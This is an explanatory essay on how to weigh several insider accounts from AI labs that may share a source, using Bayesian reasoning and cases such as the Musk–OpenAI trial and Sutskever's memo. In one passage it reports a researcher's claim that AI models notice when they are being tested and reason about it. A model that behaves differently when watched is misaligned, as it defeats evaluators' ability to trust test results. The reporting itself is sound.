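# How to weigh several insider accounts from AI labs that may share one source

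## What insider accounts are and what makes two of them independent

An insider account is a statement about an AI lab by someone who works or worked there, or who sat on its board. Since 2023, current and former staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and of its rival Anthropic have produced many such accounts, some criticising the lab and some defending it. Often several people say much the same thing, and a reader has to decide whether to count them as one source or several.

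In May 2026, jurors in California had to decide whether testimony from five insiders about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted as five pieces of evidence. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and accused Altman of betraying a plan to keep it a nonprofit. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that five witnesses who had known and worked with Altman for years had called him a liar under oath. The Associated Press, in *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026), named the five: Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jurors that every other witness contradicted Musk.

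The court never had to choose between the two counts, because the case ended before the jury could weigh its merits (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). The nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026).

### The forms an account takes and what each costs

The most visible kind of insider account is the resignation post. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff there have to stay six months before their shares vest, so he left with none. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company goes against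 his financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked more. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity in doubt. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

A joint letter spreads the risk over its signers and tends to contain only what all of them will sign. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer objected in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signers offered few details. The same people may also sign more than one document. When former OpenAI employees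 opposed the company's plan to end control by its nonprofit, Fortune found that five of them, including Kokotajlo, had joined both an open letter and a court brief, so counting each document as a separate account would count those five twice.

Someone who leaks to a reporter may lose their job if the employer finds out, but faces no penalty otherwise. In October 2026 unnamed people told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams, in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, relayed the story and the names: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals give some idea of the risk of passing on information, though OpenAI says the three broke its procedures and they dispute its account. It is hard for a reader to tell how many independent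 accounts the leak contains, because "people familiar with the matter" could be two people who were in different meetings or two who work side by side.

A complaint to a regulator may not reveal even how many people are behind it. A July 2024 letter to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers, Newsday reported. The risk whistleblowers take in complaining depends on their legal protection, which is uneven. The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers safety warnings only above a high threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law explicitly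 protects employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Sworn testimony carries the threat of prosecution for perjury. In a video deposition for the Musk trial, Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Lawyers choose the questions in such testimony. The threat of prosecution discourages deliberate lies, but a witness can still make an honest mistake or repeat a belief picked up from a colleague.

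### Credibility and independence

These costs bear on credibility, which is how far to trust one speaker on one claim. They have little bearing on independence, which is how much another speaker adds once a reader has heard the first. Coxon's lost shares are a reason to think he was not after money, but they give no reason to think that he and another departing researcher formed their views separately.

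Credibility is easy to confuse with independence. A careful, honest employee who repeats what an equally careful and honest colleague told her is credible but adds very little to the colleague's account. Musk runs a competing AI company, which is a good reason to discount what he says about Altman, but no reason to count him and the other four witnesses as a single source. A hostile witness who saw the events firsthand can add more to a trusted account than a second trusted person who did not.

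### Events, motives and forecasts

Both judgments apply to single claims, and most accounts, like Coxon's, contain many. He told Mills that models know when people are testing them and think about it, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Both claims are about events he witnessed, or would have expected to witness. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also argued that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon knows his own motives first-hand but has to infer his colleagues' from what they say and do. His warning that labs under pressure to race will have to cut corners is a forecast.

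These kinds of claim differ in how they can be checked. Logs, minutes or another person in the meeting can confirm or refute a claim about an event. Evidence about a motive is nearly always indirect. A forecast may take years to test, and some never get a clean test. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied to Coxon's post that he agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Human survival to 2036 would not show he was wrong. His reply is excellent evidence of what he believes but much weaker evidence about extinction.

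Press summaries tend to mix insiders' observations with their forecasts. Mills closes by describing Coxon as one of several people who have seen AI's peak capabilities and now warn that what they saw could end humanity. Coxon saw models that notice when they are being tested, while the end of humanity is a forecast.

One sentence of testimony can hold several claims. Murati is a first-hand witness to Altman telling her that the lawyers had cleared the model. The lawyers know first-hand whether they had cleared it, and she presumably learned that from them or from someone who had asked. The claim that Altman knew his statement was untrue is an inference about his mind. Molo's word "liar" covers all of these claims, as well as Murati's broader complaint that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", which Mother Jones quoted in *Sam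 Altman is taking a lot of punches on the witness stand* (2026). One would therefore want to know what each of the five witnesses claims before adding up their testimony.

Independent sources have to be counted separately for each claim. In an invented example, two engineers leave a lab, and both say that it skipped a safety test before a launch and that the chief executive ordered this to beat a rival's release date. One engineer was in the meeting where the chief executive gave the order and the reason. The other was not, but checked the computing logs that week and saw that nobody had run the test. The engineers are two sources for the skipped test but only one for the motive, because the second engineer knows about the rival's release date only from the first.

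### What a single account is worth

The usual measure of how strongly a report supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the case of the skipped test, suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain engineer would report it if it happened, and a 15% chance that she would report it if it did not, perhaps because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. The ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4, so the reader multiplies their earlier odds by 4. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, an 80% chance. A second reader who applies the same ratio but starts at 1 to 9, a 10% chance, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%, so the two still disagree widely after the same account.

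People tend to forget the second of those probabilities, the chance of hearing the report even if it is false. When Altman was on the stand, Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so" and, when pressed, changed his answer to yes. Honest and dishonest executives would both say yes, so the ratio is close to 1 and his answer barely changes the odds.

Much of what both sides say after a dismissal has this weakness. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A company that had retaliated would deny it, and an employee fired for cause might well dispute the cause. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, concede that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.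 Details an outsider could check would be better evidence than either denial.

### Independence, given the truth

When a second engineer reports the skipped test, multiplying by 4 again is correct only if the two accounts are independent in a fairly narrow sense. They are independent if, whether a reader assumes the claim is true or false, hearing one account gives no further help in predicting the other. Two good witnesses to a real event will agree because the event happened, so agreement alone is not a sign of dependence.

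One test of whether two accounts are independent is whether they would be likely to agree even if the claim were false. Lydia McGrew's *Finessing Independent Attestation*, an article about the Gospels as historical evidence, illustrates this with a bank robbery. Two witnesses give detailed, similar descriptions of the robber, and the descriptions fit a man called Jones. If Jones is innocent and the witnesses are independent, they both described him by coincidence. That is implausible, so their agreement is strong evidence against him. But if both got the description from the same third person, their descriptions would match whether or not Jones was guilty, and the case against him depends on how reliable that person is. There is then functionally only one source, even though neither witness copied from the other.

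The same test works for accounts from a lab. Suppose the lab ran its safety evaluation, but one of two engineers says it did not. If both engineers read the same mistaken message, we should expect the other to make the same false claim.

### How accounts come to depend on each other

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three forms of dependence, using two doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis. The doctors have shared evidence if they rely on the same test results, as two employees might rely on one memo. They confer if they pass information to each other before the patient hears from them. They have a shared background if similar training makes them prone to the same mistakes, even if they run separate tests and never speak.

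All of these forms of dependence look alike from outside, because in each one several people say the same thing. Agreement alone therefore cannot show which form is present, or whether any is. Intuition is also less reliable for some forms than for others. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review, lay people did not appreciate how redundant reports become when the sources share evidence, though they seemed to judge shared backgrounds more accurately.

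A second report usually has some value even if it isn't independent of the first. In a worked example from the same article, someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow, then raises that to 68% when a friend predicts one. If a second friend agrees, the probability rises to 82% if the two friends consulted different weather reports, but only to 76% if they consulted the same one. The second friend's agreement still helps in that case because it makes it more likely that the first friend passed the report on correctly.

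A fourth factor is selection, which determines which insiders speak and which stay silent. If forty people at a lab know of a decision and only the three who think it reckless write posts, the public hears unanimous alarm, even if the three reached their views independently. Selection can also hide alarm. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who expect nothing to come of a complaint have little reason to make one, so a lab's employees may have concerns even when none of them speaks out.

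A shared source does not make a claim false. If ten employees repeat one accurate memo, what they say is true, but the reader has only one good reason to believe it where there seemed to be ten. A company that shows its critics all know each other has reduced the number of independent accounts against it, but it has not answered the criticism. The same goes for a critic who points out that a company's defenders all repeat the same line.

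Counting several accounts as one does not accuse anybody of lying. McGrew describes a witness to a bank robbery who overhears someone else mention a mole on the robber's face and, while trying to be purely factual, comes to remember the mole herself. The two then count as one witness to the mole, though they may still count as two for the rest of what she saw. Something similar holds for both sides of the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals. Balesni, Korbak and Wang gave their version in a joint open letter, which dpa-AFX summarised in *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's version, which appears in both that report and Common Dreams, rests on a single internal investigation. Everyone involved may be sincere, but on the question of why the company fired them, this is closer to one account against one than to three against one.

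## How much a second account adds

Suppose two engineers each say that a lab skipped a safety test. Each had an 80% chance (h) of saying so if the lab skipped the test and a 20% chance (f) if it didn't, so each account has a likelihood ratio, h/f, of 4. If the accounts are independent, the chance of hearing both is h × h if the claim is true and f × f if it is false. Together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 94%.

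If a hundred accounts each have a ratio of 1, multiplying them together still gives 1. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among witnesses adds support only when they have not influenced each other and each is at least somewhat reliable. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) says that later mathematical work has essentially proved him right, though some disagree.

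### The chance that the second account is a copy

Now suppose there is some chance, c, that the second engineer merely repeats the first. If the claim is true and the first engineer has made it, the second can end up making it in two ways. She may copy, with chance c. Or she may not copy, with chance 1 − c, and then report what she knows herself, with chance h. The total is c + (1 − c)h. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives c + (1 − c)f. Her account therefore multiplies the odds by

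(c + (1 − c)h) / (c + (1 − c)f)

When c is 0, the ratio is h/f, the full value of an independent account. When c is 1, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so a pure copy adds nothing.

For the cases in between, it helps to convert the result into an effective number of accounts, the number of independent accounts that would carry the same weight. Because independent accounts multiply the odds, this number is the logarithm of the total multiplier divided by the logarithm of one account's multiplier. If c is 0.5, the two engineers together multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5, or 6, so their effective number of accounts is log 6 / log 4, or about 1.29.

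| Chance of copying (c) | Second account multiplies the odds by | Probability after both, from even odds | Effective number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 92% | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 86% | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 81% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 1 |

Even a 10% chance that the second engineer's account is copied reduces its value as evidence by more than a fifth. This is mostly because copying makes a second false report more likely when the claim is false, and the account's value relies on such a report being unlikely.

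Possible copying reduces the second account's value more when the witnesses would rarely make the claim falsely. Suppose f is 1% instead of 20%, so that a single account multiplies the odds by 80. With a 10% chance of copying, the second account multiplies them by only 7.5. However careful the second witness is, her account can't multiply the odds by more than 1/c, which is 10 here. If two insiders tell the same very specific story, one that neither would plausibly invent, the value of the second account depends almost entirely on whether the second insider got the story from the first.

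The formula assumes that copying is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. It also assumes that the copier repeats the first witness, which is different from two people reading the same document. The two friends who predicted a storm from the same weather forecast count as roughly one and a half accounts, but however many friends relied on that forecast, together they can't be more convincing than the forecast itself.

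With more than two witnesses, it also matters whether they would have copied separately or all at once. Suppose a reporter asks five engineers whether the lab skipped the test, and all five say yes. If each of the last four had a separate 50% chance of copying the first, each of their answers multiplies the odds that the lab skipped the test by 1.5. Together the four multiply the odds by about 5.1, and the five engineers count as 2.2 independent accounts. But if there is a 50% chance that all four picked up the story at the same leaving party, and a 50% chance that none did, the four together multiply the odds by only 1.4. The five then count as 1.25 accounts, fewer than two engineers would with the same 50% chance of copying. Even if the lab did skip the test, four independent witnesses would all say yes only 41% of the time, so their agreement is some evidence that they copied.

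### Averages of estimates

If five employees estimate a quantity, such as the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research, a reader can average their answers, and the errors will partly cancel out. How much the errors cancel depends on their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

Let each estimate have an error variance (its average squared error, if the estimates are not biased) of σ². The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² plus n(n − 1)ρσ², the second part coming from the pairs that err together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

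m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent estimates. As the number of estimates grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.5 even estimates from a thousand employees would count as fewer than two.

The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called the upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. It surprised other researchers too. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) tried to explain intuitively why an extra expert usually adds so little when her views correlate with those of the experts already consulted.

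Correlations between real experts are often well above 0.5. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation was 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. This may be too low, because the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, and good forecasters also agree because they are all tracking the truth. But researchers see the same pattern when they measure accuracy directly. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that averaging more professional economic forecasters keeps improving the forecast, but by rapidly shrinking amounts.

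Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding people who lower a group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. So a reader who has heard from five members of a lab's safety team may learn more from someone in finance or operations than from a sixth safety researcher, even if the sixth is better informed.

Most insider allegations, though, are yes-or-no claims, such as that a lab skipped a test, and these can't be averaged like numbers. Clemen and Winkler's model deals with numerical estimates, and they give most attention to errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). *Combining Overlapping Information*, an article on experts who share information, works through numerical and yes-or-no cases separately.

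The averaging formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no claims and can mislead. For two engineers, the chance of copying equals the correlation between their answers, given whether the claim is true. When that chance is 0.5, the formula counts them as 1.33 accounts, close to the 1.29 in the table. If each had only a 1% chance of making the claim falsely, the true figure would be 1.13, but the formula would still give 1.33. The error is larger for the five engineers and the leaving party. Every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so the formula gives 1.67 accounts, while the correct number is 1.25.

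A correlation also doesn't reflect what the witnesses said. Suppose four of those five engineers say yes and one says no. In this invented case, either all of them copied or none did, so the single no proves that none did. The no cancels one yes and the other three count in full, which raises the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. Five yeses gave only 85%. Real copying is rarely all or nothing, but one dissent can be good evidence that the others were free to disagree.

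### When a dependent account is worth more

Dependence can also help when the reader has heard only one of the reports, or when the reports conflict. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, show this with a plane crash that may have been sabotage. The odds of sabotage start even. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, examine the site, and each is wrong 20% of the time when working alone. In one scenario they work separately, and in the other Bailey accidentally gets access to Campbell's finished report before completing her own. The calculation assumes that this halves Bailey's error rate to 10% if Campbell was right and doubles it to 40% if Campbell was wrong.

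Two reports of sabotage are stronger evidence if the experts worked separately. In that case, the chance that both report sabotage is 64% if it happened and 4% if it did not, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of sabotage. If Bailey has seen Campbell's report, the chances are 72% and 8%, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The odds are lower because she is now more likely to repeat a mistake of Campbell's. Under the copying formula, her report counts as much as one from a witness with a 22% chance of copying.

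Now suppose the reader has only Bailey's report. The probability of sabotage is 80% if she worked alone and 84% if she saw Campbell's report. The second figure is higher because her report then contains some of Campbell's work as well as her own. Campbell is right 80% of the time, and Bailey is then right 90% of the time, which gives 72%. Campbell is wrong the other 20% of the time, and Bailey is then still right 60% of the time, which adds 12%.

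Finally, suppose Bailey reports sabotage and Campbell reports none. If they are equally skilled and worked separately, their reports cancel out, leaving the reader at 50%. But if Bailey had read Campbell's report before disagreeing with it, the probability of sabotage would be 60%. She would contradict Campbell 60% of the time when Campbell was wrong and 10% of the time when Campbell was right. Since Campbell is wrong 20% of the time, Bailey would correctly contradict Campbell in 12% of all cases and mistakenly do so in 8%, so she would be right in 60% of their disagreements.

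These advantages depend on Bailey using what she read with some judgement. If she sometimes copied Campbell whatever the report said, her overall error rate would stay at 20% and conflicting reports would still cancel out. Pilditch and colleagues say it is an open question how much the error rates should change. They asked 200 people to guess the new rates, and the median guesses were 15% and 36%. With those rates, the two advantages shrink to 81% against 80% and 52% against 50%. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues later proved mathematically, in *Dependencies in evidential reports* (2020), that such advantages exist for partial and contradictory reports.

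Suppose an engineer publicly posts that the lab skipped a test, and a colleague reads the post and replies that the test took place. If both are equally well placed to know and equally honest, the colleague's account deserves somewhat more weight, because she had read the first account and could have changed her mind. This doesn't hold if she would have denied the claim anyway, for instance because her job depended on it. Similarly, when a critic reads a company's explanation and rejects it, his rejection gains weight only if a good explanation would have persuaded him.

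### When the reader doubts the source

So far h and f have been fixed, as if the reader knew how reliable each witness was. Usually a reader has to judge the witness and the claim together, from the same words. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, gives a simple model of this for scientific instruments, and philosophers and psychologists have since applied the model to people. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable source says yes with probability a, whatever the facts are.

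In this model, a second account can restore trust in the first. Suppose an insider makes a startling claim, and a reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and the insider a 50% chance of being reliable. The reader also assumes that an unreliable insider would make the claim half the time, true or not. After the first account, belief in the claim rises to 25%, but trust in the insider falls to 17%, because unreliable people make unlikely claims more often than reliable people do. When a second, independent insider agrees, belief in the claim rises to 50% and trust in the first insider recovers to 33%. A third account raises these figures to 75% and 50%, and a fourth raises them to 90% and 60%. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) explains that trust should fall again if the reader then learns that the insiders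 all have the same poor training.

Suppose a reporter has one insider's word and time for one more interview. Bovens and Hartmann showed that, in this model, hearing the same thing again from the same insider is sometimes better than hearing it from somebody new. This contradicts the usual advice to find a new source, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. According to Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, the same source is better if (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5.

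For example, suppose r and a are both 0.2, so the reader has little trust in the source and an unreliable source would seldom say yes. Yeses from two different sources multiply the odds by 5.1, and two yeses from the same source multiply them by 7.25. An unreliable source would say yes twice only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that this source is reliable, and a reliable source is always right. If r is 0.6 instead, the reader has less doubt about the source to begin with, and two different sources are better. They multiply the odds by 72, compared with 39 for the same source.

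Claveau objects that unreliable sources rarely answer at random. His main example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic fault, so they would have learned little from running the same equipment again and probably getting the same result. When Claveau changes the model so that an unreliable source always leans the same way, a second report from that source adds nothing, and a separate source is always better.

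Bias seems closer to what usually worries people about insiders. An employee with a grudge will make the same accusation in every interview, and a loyal executive will deny it every time, so repetition doesn't show whether either is biased. It helps only if the worry is that the witness is guessing or has a poor memory. For example, a lawyer who asks a witness the same question months apart may catch an invented date that the witness has since forgotten.

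The usual advice to find a separate source does not always hold in Claveau's own model. When he allows sources to be partly independent, as two people from neighbouring teams might be, more independence sometimes gives weaker support. In his model this happens only if the reader thinks each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. With trust that low, a second source's agreement can even lower the reader's confidence in the claim, because the reader concludes that both sources are biased towards confirming it. The 82% threshold is not universal, since Osimani and Landes found in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of agreeing results depends on how the modeller represents unreliability. Finding a separate source remains sound advice for ordinary insiders, whom a reader trusts at least moderately.

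Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect when one source is asked about different things. Suppose a former employee confirms that his lab skipped a test, and then that it ignored a warning. If the reader already suspected that he would agree with anything a reporter suggested, the second confirmation can lower the probability that the lab is careless about safety, because it strengthens that suspicion. This happens only when the reader distrusts the source and thinks he says yes easily, and the allegations are only weak signs of carelessness.

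### When the sources talk to each other

The standard tool for harder cases is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a point and arrows show which facts directly influence others. The user supplies a table of probabilities for every point, and a computer works out how evidence about one fact should change belief in the others. Such a network can handle the case of the two friends who predicted a storm, called Alex and Jessie in a 2025 article by Pilditch and colleagues. They argue that the method fails as soon as the reader hears from a third person, Danny, who has talked to both.

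In the article's example, the reader hears only from Danny, who has heard predictions from his friends Alex and Jessie. The network needs a table of how likely Danny is to predict a storm given what his friends predict. In the example, he predicts one 70% of the time if both friends do, 30% of the time if neither does, and half the time if they disagree. With this table, Danny's prediction raises the probability of a storm to 57% whether Alex and Jessie consulted one weather forecast or two, even though that difference should matter to the reader.

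The disappearance depends partly on the table chosen. If Danny predicts a storm only when both friends do, the same network gives 82% for two forecasts and 76% for one, the same as if the reader had heard the friends directly. So a Bayesian network can sometimes preserve dependence when forecasts come through a middleman.

Filling in the table is a more serious difficulty. It has to describe what Danny actually does, including whether he noticed that his friends had consulted the same forecast and whether he discounted their agreement. The reader wanted to use the network to work out how much to discount, but has to know how Danny discounted before the network can give an answer. Working out what a perfectly rational Danny would have said doesn't help, because the reader has to interpret what the real Danny said.

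There are also practical obstacles inside a company, since outsiders seldom know who talked to whom. Colleagues also influence each other in both directions, which creates loops that a standard Bayesian network does not allow. A departing employee who says that many colleagues share her fears is in Danny's position, and even she may not know how many of them reached that view separately.

Readers can still look for detail, or ask for it. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, Sue, Janice and Steve all report a bear in the neighbourhood. If each says that somebody saw a bear, there might have been three sightings. If each says that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, there was clearly only one. Similarly, "Several people told me the lab skipped the test" is hard to weigh, while "the engineer on duty that night told me, and so did the person who checked the logs" lets a reader count the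 sources.

The other is to try a range of values for c instead of settling on one. For the two engineers, a 20% chance of copying leaves the reader 90% confident that the lab skipped the test, and an 80% chance leaves the reader 82% confident. Full independence would give 94%, and pure copying 80%. Across this whole range, the lab probably skipped the test. If the decision calls for more than 90% confidence, it is worth finding out whether the engineers had talked.

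## Accounts that rest on the same documents or the same informant

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors signed the document that removed Sam Altman as chief executive, as Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had already sent the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a 52-page memo about Altman. On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman lied consistently and set his executives against one another. The memo also contained episodes, screenshots and the names of colleagues the directors might want to talk to, so a reader could easily have taken it for the combined testimony of many people. When lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025, he said that much of its content had reached him through one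 informant, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

### Where the memo came from

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who was also his source for several of the stories. He had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran before OpenAI, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. She also told him that Altman had played her off against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about the Y Combinator claim or Brockman about the Stripe claim. He said that checking had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

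The same is true of the allegation that mattered most at the later trial, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought the model needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft had created that board to review risky models before release (Local News Matters, 2026). Sutskever got all the screenshots for this section of the memo from Murati and did not speak to Kwon. In 2023 he thought he knew whether the model had gone through the board and whether Altman had wanted it to, but by the time of the deposition he could not say.

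Some of Sutskever's memo came from his own experience. He testified that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he witnessed only what Altman told him, and had to rely on Pachocki or someone else for what Altman told Pachocki. Sutskever had also been on one side of an older dispute, in which Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, though he admitted he didn't know exactly what they were.

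His low opinion of Altman predated the memo. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had told the independent directors what he thought before they asked him for supporting screenshots. This suggests that he had reasons for his opinion besides Murati's material and was not just repeating her account. But it also means that he gathered the material to support a conclusion he already held.

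If Murati misremembered what Lightcap told her, the Y Combinator story is wrong. The memo also included screenshots of texts between Altman and Brockman. If genuine, these show what the two men wrote whether or not she is reliable, but a reader can't see the messages she didn't pass on.

Murati also talked to the directors herself. According to Field, Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman. The directors thus heard from Murati both directly and through Sutskever. For the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, a director who took the memo as confirmation of what Murati had said would have been counting her account twice.

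A story also becomes weaker evidence as people pass it along. Suppose that Lightcap tells Murati a story, Murati tells Sutskever, and each of the three gets it right 90% of the time and otherwise turns it into its opposite. Lightcap's own account would multiply the odds that the story is true by 9. Murati's version is right if both she and Lightcap are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time, so it multiplies the odds by only 4.6. Sutskever's version is right 76% of the time and multiplies them by 3.1. Lightcap's account is stronger evidence than the other two combined, and someone who has already heard it gains nothing from them, because they know about the matter only through him.

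### The ceiling on shared evidence

When several witnesses rely on the same document, their accounts together can't be stronger evidence than the document itself. The more accurately they read it, the fewer accounts it takes to get close to that limit.

Suppose a document favours a claim by 4 to 1. There is an 80% chance that it points towards the claim if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if the claim is false. Several witnesses read it separately, and each reads it correctly 90% of the time. All n of them will support the claim in two situations: the document points towards it and they all read it correctly, or the document points the other way and they all misread it. The chances of hearing n supporting accounts are therefore

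if the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ

if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ

For one witness, these probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a likelihood ratio of 2.85. For two, they are 0.65 and 0.17, which give a ratio of 3.82. With more witnesses, the chance that everyone misread the document becomes negligible, and the ratio approaches 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, which is the likelihood ratio of the document itself.

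| Accounts that agree | Same document, read correctly 90% of the time | Same document, read correctly 60% of the time | Independent accounts worth 2.85 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 1.27 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 1.60 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 1.97 | 23 |
| 10 | just under 4 | 3.76 | about 35,000 |

Starting from even odds, three careful readers of the document raise the probability of the claim to just under 80%, while three independent witnesses would raise it to 96%. The effective number of accounts from careful readers cannot exceed 1.33, however many there are. One extra witness with separate evidence, also with a likelihood ratio of 2.85, would raise the three readers' combined ratio from 3.98 to 11.3.

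Extra readers are more useful when a document is hard to interpret. If each reads it correctly only 60% of the time, one reader's opinion is weak evidence, and ten who agree are much stronger evidence. Hearing from several experts who have read a lab's safety report is therefore useful when the report is long and technical, although the ceiling is still 4.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general result of this kind in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, responding to a theorem that goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Under that theorem, if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time. But jurors in a real court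 all see the same evidence, and adding jurors won't help if that evidence is misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

In their model, the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given only the truth. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should conclude that the evidence is misleading, and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If that chance is 80%, the majority of the 101 jurors with 60% skill is right about 79% of the time, instead of 98%.

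Dietrich and List also conclude that if conviction requires more certainty than the evidence can give, even a unanimous jury can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is. In the example above, a reader who needs to be 90% sure will never get there by asking more people who have read the same document. They add that Condorcet's result usually held in older models, in which jurors follow opinion leaders, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. The majority approached certainty more slowly in those models, but it doesn't approach certainty at all when jurors share the same evidence.

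The three directors who received Sutskever's memo were in the same position as these jurors wherever they had no other information. Their ceiling depends on how likely such a memo would be if Altman were no less honest than other chief executives. Someone looking for messages in which a chief executive contradicts himself could probably find some at most companies, so a memo like this deserves a lower ratio than the same number of damning messages in a random sample.

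### The five witnesses

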